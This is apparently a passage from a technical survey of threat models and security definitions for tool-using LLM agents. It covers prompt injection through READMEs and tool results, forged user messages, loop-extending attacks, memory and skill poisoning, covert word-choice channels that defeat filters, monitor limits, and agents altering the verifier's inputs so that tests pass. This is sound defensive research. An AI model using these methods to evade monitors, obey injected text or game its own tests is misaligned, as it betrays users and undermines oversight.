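In robotics, B(s) is usually a ball, so the adversary may show any state within a distance ε of the true one. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) applies this idea to conversations with language models. However, the distance between two texts is a poor guide to how misleading it would be to show one in place of the other. "All tests passed" and "No tests passed" differ by one word, while completely rewriting a test log can leave its meaning unchanged. *Position* (2025) notes that researchers almost always leave the search space for attacks on language models unbounded, which makes attacks and defences hard to compare.

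An alternative is to define B(s) by which channels the adversary can write to. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, lets the adversary replace selected observations but not the system prompt, the user's task, past actions or the model's weights. *CoER* (2026) restricts the attacker to text at specified places in tool results. Let the state be a list of channel contents, s = (c₁, …, cₙ), and let W be the set of channels the adversary can write to. B(s) then contains every state that matches s outside W, subject to any limit on length. For the adversary who maintains a library used by the accounting program, W contains only the README file.

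This definition is easy to check, but it makes B(s) enormous. Some text in the README may change the agent's action completely, in which case Zhang and colleagues' bound is useless. The safest policy may be to ignore the channel, as in the shipping example, but the agent could then miss legitimate instructions. *RAISED* (2026) points out that tool results can contain these, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox.

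Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove a general version of this trade-off. If a genuine situation and a forged one look identical to the agent, any policy must act with the same probability in both, so making the agent cautious enough to block more attacks also blocks more legitimate actions. In their experiment, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. With up to 15 revisions in each of three attempts, the attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant could not verify.

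Whether such identical-looking situations exist depends on what the agent can check, and the theorem does not establish that they always do. Signing the user's messages would remove forged ones from B(s) without making the agent ignore real ones, so better verification can improve both safety and usefulness where changing the policy alone can't.

### Memory and updates change the process

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's rule stays the same over time and depends only on the current state. This can miss attacks in which each perturbation depends on the previous one, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) show in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They limited how much a perturbation could change from one step to the next, so that it kept pushing a simulated robot in a similar direction. A robot trained to withstand ordinary worst-case perturbations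 tended to fall to one side under these perturbations. An attacker who tells the accounting agent a consistent story across several files might similarly be more effective than one whose false statements contradict each other.

Some of these dependencies fit into the model if the state is large enough. *CoER* makes the process Markov again by including both sides' histories and the attacker's remaining budget in the state. Memory can also be included, but this changes the type of attack. In a state-adversarial process, a false observation leaves the true state unchanged. Once memory is part of the state, storing a false lesson changes that state, so an attack on an observation becomes an attack on a transition.

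Updates cause a deeper problem because they change the policy, and the proof that a best adversary is easy to define requires a fixed π. The proof therefore applies to only one version of the weights at a time. An evaluator could add the weights to the state and treat each update as a transition, but the state would then contain billions of numbers, far too many for the exact methods to handle.

The environment may also change between episodes, for instance when developers retrain the simulator. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an adversary who picks new transition probabilities for each episode. If the first state reveals which ones the adversary picked, the best policy has to remember that state throughout the episode. The best policy for the average transition probabilities may be far from optimal for the actual sequence. Testing the accounting agent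 against an "average" simulator could therefore favour a policy that does badly against the actual simulators.

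## How do security games and authorisation rules apply to language-model parts?

Decision-process models need transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for an agent that reads and writes text. A security game, the usual way to define security in cryptography, needs only a list of the adversary's permitted moves and a rule for deciding who won. The system under attack can be any procedure an evaluator can run, including a language model. Games can cover attacks on training as well as on a finished model, but the game described here does not record who wrote each piece of text the model reads. Authorisation rules address this omission by checking whether the person or document behind an action had the right to order it.

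### From encryption to training data

In a common game for encryption, the adversary chooses two messages of equal length. A referee flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands over the result, and the adversary guesses which message it contains. Random guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is Pr[win] − ½. An encryption method is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage. The definition limits what the adversary can see and compute but not how it attacks, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

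Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, use a similar game to test whether a model reveals its training data. The adversary supplies n − 1 training examples and two candidates for the nth. The referee trains a model with one of the candidates, and the adversary inspects the model and guesses which one was used. The paper proves that very strong protection makes a model useless. For example, a classifier that sorts pictures of cats and dogs can be right with probability at most ½ + nε, where ε is the best adversary's advantage. This bound excludes an accurate classifier only if ε is far below 1/(2n), which is one in two million for a million pictures, so the proof does not rule out accurate models that protect each picture less strictly.

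### A game with learning rounds and four access flags

The main game in the paper by Villa and colleagues covers a model's whole lifecycle. In each of r learning rounds, one procedure draws training data from a fixed collection called the source, and another updates the model. Inference then takes a prompt (the user's request), a context (system instructions, stored data and tool output) and the model, and produces a result. A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) equals 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

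Four flags determine the adversary's access:

| Flag | What the adversary may do | Example for the accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | Read the model after a given round | Download published weights |
| inject_learn | Replace the training data in a given round | Slip bad examples into an early stage of training |
| inject_infer | Choose the context during inference | Write the documentation that the agent reads |
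| black_box | Send queries to the finished model | Use the agent as an ordinary customer |

The game then runs as follows:

1. In each round, the system draws its training data, the adversary replaces them if it has the flag for that round, and the model learns.
2. The adversary chooses a prompt and a context. Without inject_infer, the game empties the context.
3. The model produces a result.
4. The adversary wins if φ is 0, unless the win is trivial.

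A win is trivial if, for example, the adversary trains the model to answer that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can. A second predicate, ψ, takes the record of the game as input and cancels such wins. Villa and colleagues give no general rule for ψ. A backdoor has much the same structure as the elephant attack, because a supplier trains the model to misbehave on a trigger and then presents the trigger. A ψ broad enough to cancel the elephant attack might cancel the backdoor too, so an evaluator needs to publish ψ along with the result.

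The model sometimes fails even without an attacker. The paper calls a system p-complete if its result is valid with probability at least p, no matter which efficient procedure picks the prompt and context from the source. The adversary's advantage is Pr[win] − (1 − p), the failure rate beyond what is expected without an attack. If the accounting agent is 0.9-complete and an attack makes it fail in 35% of episodes, the advantage is 25 percentage points.

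A developer can easily distort this baseline by understating p. Claiming a p of 0.7 reduces the advantage of the same attack to 5 points. The literal definition has a worse problem, because "whichever efficient procedure" includes one that always picks a task the agent always fails, which makes p zero and prevents any adversary from having a positive advantage. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring p on a stated mix of ordinary tasks, but the result then holds only for that mix.

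The game supplies most of the six fields of a threat model. The predicate φ gives the failure condition, the flags give access and timing, and any part without a flag is trusted. The budget is less precise, because the game only requires the adversary to run in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size), while a test needs a specific number of attempts. The inject_infer flag is also coarse, because it gives the adversary control of the entire context instead of listing the channels that the adversary can write to.

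### When one module proposes and another checks

Many agents use one part to produce a result and another to accept or reject it. Villa and colleagues model this by splitting the predicate φ into two conditions that must both hold, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂. For the accounting agent, φ₁ could mean that the fix is safe to run and φ₂ that it works. A proposer, which they call the "creative" module, is meant to produce a result that satisfies φ₂. A checker, the "boring" module, accepts or rejects the proposal according to φ₁. The system releases the proposal if the checker accepts it and returns an empty result if not.

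Their theorem states that if each module is complete and secure for its own condition, the combination is complete and secure for φ. The proof adds the failure probabilities: 1 − p ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). For example, if the proposer's error rate is 5% and the checker's is 3%, the overall error rate is at most 8%, whether or not the errors are independent.

The proof works only if an empty result counts as valid, which its appendix does not specify. Suppose the proposer writes a fix that works but is unsafe, and the checker correctly rejects it. Neither module has made an error by its own standard, but the user gets nothing. If φ counts this as a failure, the sum of the two error rates does not include it. If all the proposer's fixes work but are unsafe, and the checker is perfect, both error rates are zero and the user never gets a fix.

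The proof holds once rejection counts as acceptable, because every remaining failure is then a released fix that either doesn't work, which is the proposer's error, or is unsafe, which is the checker's error. But an agent that always returns nothing would get a perfect score, so the evaluator also has to report how often the agent delivers a valid fix. If 20% of proposals work but are unsafe, up to 28% of tasks could end without a valid fix.

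The rate of unsafe fixes alone is at most the checker's 3% error rate, because the system releases an unsafe fix only when the checker errs. Under attack, the proof also adds the adversary's advantages. If an attack can raise the proposer's error rate by 10 points and the checker's by 2, the combined rate is at most 20%. These sums are valid only if the checker's error rate holds for whatever the proposer actually writes, so an evaluator who measures the checker on edits written by people can't simply add the result to the proposer's error rate.

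### Does a good enough checker always exist?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some settings it does not. Its main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of time to solve it, even with many computers. One version requires squaring a number t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut.

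The first result concerns prompt filters. A malicious user locks a harmful request in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an otherwise ordinary-looking prompt. A specially constructed model recovers the puzzle, solves it and obeys the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

One result on output filters assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult whatever determines harm. The proof takes any model M and constructs a second model M′ and a definition of harm. M′ hides messages in its choice of words, and the hidden message determines whether an output counts as harmful. No efficient filter can tell the outputs of M′ from those of M, even one that runs longer than the model.

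Villa and colleagues reply that this construction changes both the proposer and φ, and gives the two a covert channel that the checker can't read. A checker that misses the hidden message is not complete for the new φ. Their theorem assumes a complete checker, so the two results are consistent. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether a complete checker exists for the harm an evaluator cares about.

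Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived and that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. In the running example, a program can read the command log and see whether the policy ran a download from an unlisted address, so the impossibility result is no obstacle. The result matters more for a subtle flaw in the edited code that someone might exploit a year later. For such cases, Villa and colleagues suggest that the proposer write code with enough structure and documentation for the checker to verify it. This depends on a cooperative proposer, but a policy rewarded for passing the check may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes instead.

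### Experience that the policy produces itself

The game fits a modular loop poorly in one important respect, because its data-generation procedure takes only the source as input and returns part of it. But the accounting agent learns from episodes that its current policy produces, with rewards from the verifier, so no fixed source contains those episodes before training begins.

An adversary with both see_model and inject_learn could run the current model and submit the resulting episodes as training data. The game can therefore represent training on the model's own episodes as an attack. The completeness game has no adversary and cannot represent it, so the baseline 1 − p leaves out reward hacking that arises without an attacker. The proposer-and-checker construction has a similar gap because it trains the checker first and the proposer afterwards, on separate data. The proposer therefore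 never learns from the checker's verdicts, which are the reward in a modular loop.

An extended game would generate each round's data from the source, the current model, the simulator, the verifier and memory, with a flag for whether the attacker can write to each channel between them. It would also need to let the attacker respond to the agent during an episode. The published game fixes the context before inference starts, but a real attacker might choose the next tool result after seeing the agent's last action. The theorem about combining modules would then need a new proof, because the checker's errors would affect what the proposer learns.

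### Who authorised the action?

The predicate φ checks a result against the prompt and context but has no separate input for where the text came from. "Download this program and run it" could be an instruction from the user or a line in a stranger's README. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which text that entered as data gains the authority of an instruction. The agent becomes a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its own powers for someone who lacks them.

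*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes authorisation depend on an execution context, so an action that is secure in one context can be a violation in another. The context is C = (u, Tr, M, E, S, G), where u is the user's prompt, Tr is the actions and observations so far, M is the memory, E is the state of the environment, S is the set of authenticated sources, and G is a graph showing which sources may access or influence which others.

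Five functions extract what a judgement needs from this context. The authors call them oracles because they define ideal answers without explaining how to compute them:

- Hₚ finds the objective o₀ in the user's prompt.
- H_Tr returns 1 if the actions so far serve that objective, and 0 otherwise.
- Hₐ does the same for a single action.
- I identifies the inputs that acted as instructions for the action.
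- L traces each input to its sources.

An action is secure if it satisfies four properties:

| Property | Condition | How the accounting agent could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The objective is permitted and H_Tr = 1 | It stops fixing the export and redesigns the invoices |
| Action alignment | Hₐ = 1 | While fixing the export, it looks up staff medical records |
| Source authorisation | The instructions came from authenticated sources | It runs a program because a README told it to |
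| Data isolation | G permits every flow of information | It copies one customer's records into a file that another customer can read |

Siu and colleagues use these properties to define attacks. Indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective (Hₐ = 0). An email that makes a summarising agent send out customer data meets both conditions. If the user asked the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's instruction to "bake at 350°F" meets only the first. In direct prompt injection, an authenticated user asks for something that conflicts with the developer's instructions, such as an explanation of a confidential pricing method. If no context could make the objective acceptable, as with building a bioweapon, the attack is a jailbreak.

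### A clause that does no work

The combined definition of security has a logical flaw. Writing A for action alignment, it amounts to:

secure ⟺ task alignment ∧ A ∧ (every instruction's source is authenticated ∨ A) ∧ data isolation.

The action is secure only if A holds, and whenever A holds, the condition in brackets is also true. Deleting that condition would never change a verdict, so source authorisation has no effect.

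An example in the same paper conflicts with this. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, the recipe website contains the text "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant obeys. Siu and colleagues call this a violation of source authorisation even though the purchase serves the task and both alignment properties hold. Under their formula, however, the purchase is secure unless the data-isolation rules forbid it. It also isn't an indirect injection under their definition, because Hₐ is 1.

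Deleting "∨ A" would catch the payment but would also forbid following the recipe. It would still miss a user who asks for every employee's salary without permission to see them. Siu and colleagues say that an agent violates source authorisation if it complies with this request, but the user passes the clause because they are authenticated, even though authentication doesn't give them authority over a particular choice.

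A repaired clause should therefore require that the source of an instruction had authority over every choice the instruction determined, either directly or through delegation by someone who had it. A choice is which tool to call or what value to pass to it. A user who says "follow this recipe" lets the recipe set the oven temperature but not the payment method. To apply the clause, an evaluator needs a record of who delegated which choices to whom.

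The record of what a user has approved has to be specific. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses an assistant that needs approval before sending a message. If the user approves use of the sending tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data. If the user approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time messages may learn whether the private data match the approved text.

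In the later *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define indirect injection as a violation of source authorisation alone. They now judge action alignment against the objective the agent is currently pursuing, so an action can count as aligned even when an attacker supplied the objective. This makes source authorisation a separate check. Without a rule for delegation, however, that check would also flag harmless instructions in a document the user asked the agent to follow.

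| What the accounting agent does | Siu and colleagues' framework | Siu and colleagues' later paper | With the repaired clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads customer data because a README says to | Indirect injection | Indirect injection | Violation |
| Runs the project's usual test command, as the README instructs | No injection | Indirect injection, unless the README is an authorised source | Allowed if the user delegated build instructions |
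| Downloads a library it needs from an unknown server named in the README | No injection if the download serves the task | Indirect injection, unless the README is an authorised source | Violation unless the user delegated the choice of server |

The later paper argues that an action's content can't show whether the action is legitimate. One of its authors reviewed all 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP, and found a plausible legitimate version of each. For instance, sending $30,000 in amounts below $10,000 could be a way to make a down payment within daily transfer limits. Plausible explanations are easy to find, and some of these requests would still justify checking with the user. But the review supports testing who gave the instruction as well as what the agent did.

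### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

Dongol proposes a definition that requires neither φ nor a way to identify which inputs acted as instructions. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. They differ only in that the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. A leak is a pair of runs that have the same attacker input but different secrets, and that look different to the attacker.

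For example, suppose a user lets an assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an email that isn't a request tricks the assistant into sending the calendar, this isn't a violation under the definition, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. If the injection makes the assistant send a password-reset code as well, that is a violation, because no email could make the reference agent send the code.

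Dongol proves that one defence works for every plan. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injected instruction causes a single call, that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. When an agent fails the definition, an evaluator can run the disproof as a test, because it specifies a pair of secrets, what the attacker sends, and how what the attacker sees would differ between the two runs.

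This approach has a narrower scope because a trusted planner must produce the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The accounting policy chooses each command based on the output of the last one, so it has no such plan and no reference agent. Dongol also leaves out attacks that make an agent take actions, such as deleting files, without leaking anything. A monitor that blocks every call is trivially secure, so an evaluator has to measure task completion separately, as with a checker that rejects everything.

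The definition can also accept large leaks. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and learn whether the guess was right. For any two secrets, some guess would get different answers from the reference agent. An injection that reveals the entire secret therefore counts as secure, even though a single guess reveals at most one bit.

### Rules that hold separately can fail together

Relative security can fail when parts that satisfy it separately are combined. Dongol describes a summarising agent that is secure when it can access only an inbox or only the web, but leaks information when it can access both. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later makes the repository readable by everyone. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

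*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) proves a more general limit on monitors that check one action at a time. If such a monitor never raises a false alarm, it can't detect violations of any rule that can be tested only by comparing two runs, whatever model it uses. Suppose, for example, that the accounting agent must quote the same price to any two customers with identical orders. If it quotes two different prices, each may be acceptable by itself, so the monitor can't flag either one without sometimes flagging an honest quote. None of the six guardrails the paper surveys compares runs.

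This is consistent with the theorem about proposers and checkers. That theorem adds up failures of φ, which applies to one result at a time and so can't express a rule about pairs of runs. An evaluator who needs such a rule has to define the failure condition over both runs and keep the records needed to compare them.

Failures of this general kind can occur without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a competitive multi-agent setting in which a deployed monitor missed harm done through an authorised action. Testing only with injected text would also have missed this harm, because no adversary was involved.

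### Using definitions that nobody can compute

One objection is that nobody can compute φ or the oracles. Villa and colleagues say that φ is not implementable, and Siu and colleagues call instruction attribution an open problem. A cryptographic proof typically links an adversary's success to a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. A claim that a checker errs 3% of the time has no comparable support, so the error rate has to be measured.

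Siu and colleagues reply that an ideal definition specifies what information a check needs, so people can see what a given defence leaves out. They report that on AgentDojo, two defences that approximate Hₐ cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%, while those that approximate only I or L cut them by at most 28%. A rough approximation can also make the agent less useful, as one of the two stronger defences reduced its success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

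The reply is more convincing for tests than for live use. An evaluator who plants a line in a README knows its source, and can run the agent repeatedly with and without the line to see whether it changes what the agent does. This comparison approximates instruction attribution. If a program can check the failure condition, such as the forbidden download, the evaluator does not need Hₐ. A monitor in live use has to infer all of this from text that an attacker may have written.

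An approximation is useful only if its error is small compared with the effect being measured. Suppose a judge finds failures in 10% of ordinary episodes and 15% of attacked ones, which suggests an advantage of 5 points. If the judge may be wrong in up to 4% of episodes in each group, the true advantage could be anywhere from −3 to 13 points. Errors may also be more common under attack, because text that misleads the agent can also mislead a language-model judge, so people should check a sample of attacked episodes separately.

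## How can the planner be attacked?

An adversary can redirect the whole agent by influencing how the planner chooses steps, revises them or decides to stop, even if the policy carries out every step correctly. For example, text from a README can end up in the accounting agent's plan, although the README has no authority over the agent.

### The planner's channels

| Channel | How an adversary might write to it | What the adversary gains |
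|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sends the request as a malicious user, or alters it on the way | A new objective for the whole task |
| Observations | Edits a file, web page or tool result that the agent reads | Extra steps, or different values in existing steps |
| Tool descriptions | Publishes or alters a tool that the agent loads | Influence over which tools the planner picks, from the first step |
| Plan handed to the policy | Edits the file or message that carries the plan | Steps the planner never chose |
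| Decision to stop | Plants false reports of progress in anything the planner reads | Wasted work, or an unfinished job marked as done |

The plan and the decision to stop are outputs, so an adversary normally reaches them through the planner's inputs. But if the planner saves its plan in the repository, any script that the policy runs could change the saved plan. A planner that compares simulated futures also takes input from the simulator.

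### How injected text changes a plan

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, divide the harness into two functions. The first, φ, builds the model's context. The second, ψ, turns the model's output into an action, and may block the action or ask for confirmation. Suppose the accounting agent opens a library's README in which someone has presented a malicious download as part of the setup:

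1. The harness adds the file's contents to the history τ as an observation.
2. φ combines τ with the stored memory and skills into one context. It may label the README as untrusted, but the label is only more text, and the model may not act on it.
3. The model generates the next part of the plan. Genuine READMEs often list setup steps, so the download looks like an ordinary part of the job.
4. ψ converts the step into a command. The command is well formed and the agent may use the network, so it runs unless a rule forbids this particular download.
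5. The harness adds the command and its result to τ. The download now appears among the agent's own past actions, and later steps can build on it.

An injection can also succeed without changing the list of steps. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced failed defences to six kinds of flaw, including loose control over the choice of tool and over the values passed to it. If the accounting agent was already going to download a library, the attacker only has to change the address. A monitor that compares the tools used with the tools expected would not detect the change.

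### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A plan can cause harm through steps that each serve the task. Siu and colleagues give the example of a file copied into a repository that later becomes public. Similarly, the accounting agent might copy customer records into a debugging folder, add the folder to the release package so that colleagues can repeat the test, and publish the release. A monitor that checks only whether the current action suits the task could approve all three steps.

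To catch this, a monitor has to carry information from one step to the next. It could mark every file that contains customer data, copy the mark to any duplicate, and block the publication of marked files. This rule would also block a release containing only anonymised records, unless someone had defined when the mark can be removed.

Ruan and colleagues test their defence against an attack of this kind. A model in the role of the user splits a harmful goal into individually plausible requests, some of which plant something for a later one to trigger. It chooses each request after seeing what the agent has done so far. An outsider who can only edit a README has a harder task, because they must plant the pieces beforehand and the agent may never read them all.

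### Keeping an agent from stopping

*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent keep running after it has finished its task. The adversary plants text suggesting that the task is incomplete. If a normal run takes T steps and an attacked run takes T′, the attack succeeds when T′ > αT, for a chosen α above 1. The adversary knows the type of task but can't see the system prompt, and can't change the planted text once the run has started. The agent's final answer may still be correct, so an evaluator who checks only the answer would miss the attack.

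Xu and colleagues wrote ten kinds of text, including false progress scores, invented system messages, and praise that encourages more work. They tested each kind on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, with eight models and five runs per combination. The number of steps rose 2.33-fold on average. Praise had the largest effect, at 2.71-fold, but a few combinations reduced the number of steps. Circular prerequisites, for example, cut the steps taken by the model Kimi-K2-Thinking to 0.89 times the normal number.

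History questions were the most vulnerable, and open-ended tasks were generally more vulnerable than tasks whose results the agent could check. Fake system messages raised the number of steps 3.58-fold on technology questions but only 1.68-fold on mathematics. If this pattern holds, the accounting agent should be fairly resistant while it is making a failing test pass, and more vulnerable when asked to "improve the documentation".

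The same paper presents an automated attacker, also called LoopTrap. It makes eight short runs to test which kinds of text affect an agent, writes a version for the task at hand, and revises it after each failure. The average increase was 3.57-fold and the largest 25-fold. With α set at 2 and a budget of 20 episodes, each allowing up to three attempts, it succeeded on 86.3% of agent-task pairs, compared with 71.7% for the best fixed text for each model. But LoopTrap revises its text by reading the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outsider normally can't see, so its results apply best to an attacker who can practice on a copy of the agent.

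The experiments used simulated tools, and the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than those in the 2026 system cards. The paper is also inconsistent about which models are most at risk. Its summary puts GPT-4o highest and Gemini-3-Pro lowest, while its breakdown by type of text puts GPT-4o-mini highest and GLM-5 lowest, so the overall effect is more credible than any ranking. The threat model omits the opposite attack, in which false evidence of success makes an agent stop too early.

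Dehghantanha and Homayoun say an agent's loop ends when the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Of these conditions, only the budget is easy to enforce without interpreting text. If the accounting agent usually needs 20 steps and the limit is 60, injected text can at most triple the length of a typical task, but a legitimate task that needs 70 steps will fail. Xu and colleagues suggest having an independent module check progress against objective criteria. The verifier could do this in a modular loop, though each check during an episode might reveal something about the hidden tests.

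### How often does prompt injection succeed?

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports the attacker's resources and the number of attempts behind each success rate. The security firm Gray Swan ran the first test in the table and built Shade, the attacker used in the coding and screen-control tests. The extra safeguards are "probes", which inspect tool results for injected instructions. In the browser test, a second classifier also blocks dangerous actions.

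| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the attacker had to work with | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Attacks written against other models and chosen because they transfer well | 15 | 1.0% chance that at least one works | Not reported |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 scenarios | 0% |
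| Screen control, 14 scenarios | An attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios | 0.07%; 2 scenarios |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | An attacker trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same 40 scenarios | A stronger attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 scenarios | 12.80%; 36 scenarios |

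On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others fell between 24% and 53%. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic does not know which safeguards the other companies' public services include. Changes to the benchmark also make scores hard to compare over time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, while the September card reports 4.8%. In between, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test set-up had changed, so the higher rate may not mean the model had become weaker.

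Success rates per attempt and per scenario can differ widely. The earlier coding attacker succeeded in only 9.26% of attempts but broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once. If every scenario had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have broken all 40, so the nine that were never broken were probably much harder. There was a similar gap for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it in a screen-control test succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

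The relevant figure depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get many attempts at one target, since repeated failures make detection more likely. But it points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. An attacker who needs only one victim then has a thousand chances without trying any target twice.

In a threat model, the planner includes any model that can take over its work. In the coding tests, when a classifier suspected a cybersecurity risk, it passed the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and nearly nine in ten of those ended in a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself did. The two groups contained different requests, so this doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the diverted ones.

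Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### Attackers who adapt

The clearest evidence on adaptation comes from the two coding attackers, because both were tested on the same scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning enabled, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%. Probes reduced the stronger attacker's rate to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Anthropic describes the stronger test as highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the exact scenarios, so 90.93% is a poor estimate of what an ordinary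 criminal would achieve. However, the result does show that the earlier 2.68% reflected the attacker's weakness more than the model's robustness.

Ji and colleagues instead designed attacks around the flaws they had found in particular defences. Making an injected action resemble the user's task raised the success rate up to fourfold. Targeting the language models that check for injections raised it nearly fivefold. A third attack exploited incomplete isolation of untrusted text and exposed a previously unknown vulnerability in one defence. These multiples apply to specific defences, and a fourfold rise from 2% would still leave most attacks failing. The paper also cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who used search methods and human testers to get past 12 defences.

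### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

Some designs do not rely on the model to recognise an injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one called CaMeL. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, but never receives the results of those calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each call.

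Text in an email can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, an attacker who edits the notes can still substitute another address. The policy then has to specify whether an address from that source is acceptable, or require the user's approval. Someone has to write these policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start approving everything.

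CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop would probably be larger for the accounting agent, which can't know which file to edit until it has read the error messages. A program could open the file named in the error and request a correction from the second model, but that model would write the correction after reading untrusted text, so an attacker could introduce a flaw into the code without changing the plan.

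CaMeL also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the user reads, such as a false summary of an email. It limits attacks that try to keep the loop from stopping, because injected text can't extend a program with a fixed number of steps. A program that repeats a step for every item in a list is still exposed if the attacker controls the list.

### When tests trust memory and tool descriptions

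Ji and colleagues trust everything the agent can access except the results of its tools. Like CaMeL, they therefore trust the memory and the tool descriptions. This assumption makes a test of injected observations easier to interpret, but designs that fix the plan early depend heavily on it. If the planner reads tool descriptions before writing its program, a malicious description can shape the plan before the separation takes effect. The interpreter would then run the corrupted program, stopping it only where a policy forbade a call. A false lesson retrieved from memory at the same stage could have the same effect.

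Ruan and colleagues tested attacks through contaminated memory and malicious skills as well as through observations. They built a defence that a language model revises after each failure, and measured it against fixed attacks it had not seen during those revisions. The attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time through observations, 6.7% through contaminated memory and 10.2% through malicious skills. Testing only observations would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

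Even these tests start with a false record already in memory, so the 6.7% success rate doesn't include the chance of getting it there. If an attacker managed that in one attempt out of ten, the chance of planting a record and then succeeding in a given later task would be about 0.7%. If the agent stored almost anything it read, the chance would be close to 6.7%. An evaluator of the accounting agent could measure both stages by starting with an empty memory, letting the agent read the hostile README in one task, and checking what it stores and what it does in the next task.

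## How can the verifier be made to reward the wrong thing?

Even with a sound plan, an agent can pass when it should fail, and training then reinforces the behaviour that led to the pass. The agent may be able to alter the verifier or the files the verifier reads. The check may be incomplete, or a language model acting as judge may be mistaken. An evaluator has to test for each weakness separately, because fixing one does little to fix the others.

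| Weakness | How it could occur with the accounting agent | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can alter the verifier or its inputs | The policy changes a settings file that the hidden tests load, and every test passes | Keep everything the verifier depends on out of the agent's reach |
| The check is incomplete | The hidden tests cover only two months, and the fix works only for those | Test more of what the user asked for |
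| A language-model judge is mistaken | The judge reads the edit and finds it convincing, but the export still drops a day | Give the judge evidence that the agent did not write |

The categories can overlap. If the judge's evidence includes the agent's own account of its work, a mistaken verdict may also be a successful manipulation by the agent.

### When the agent can change its own tests

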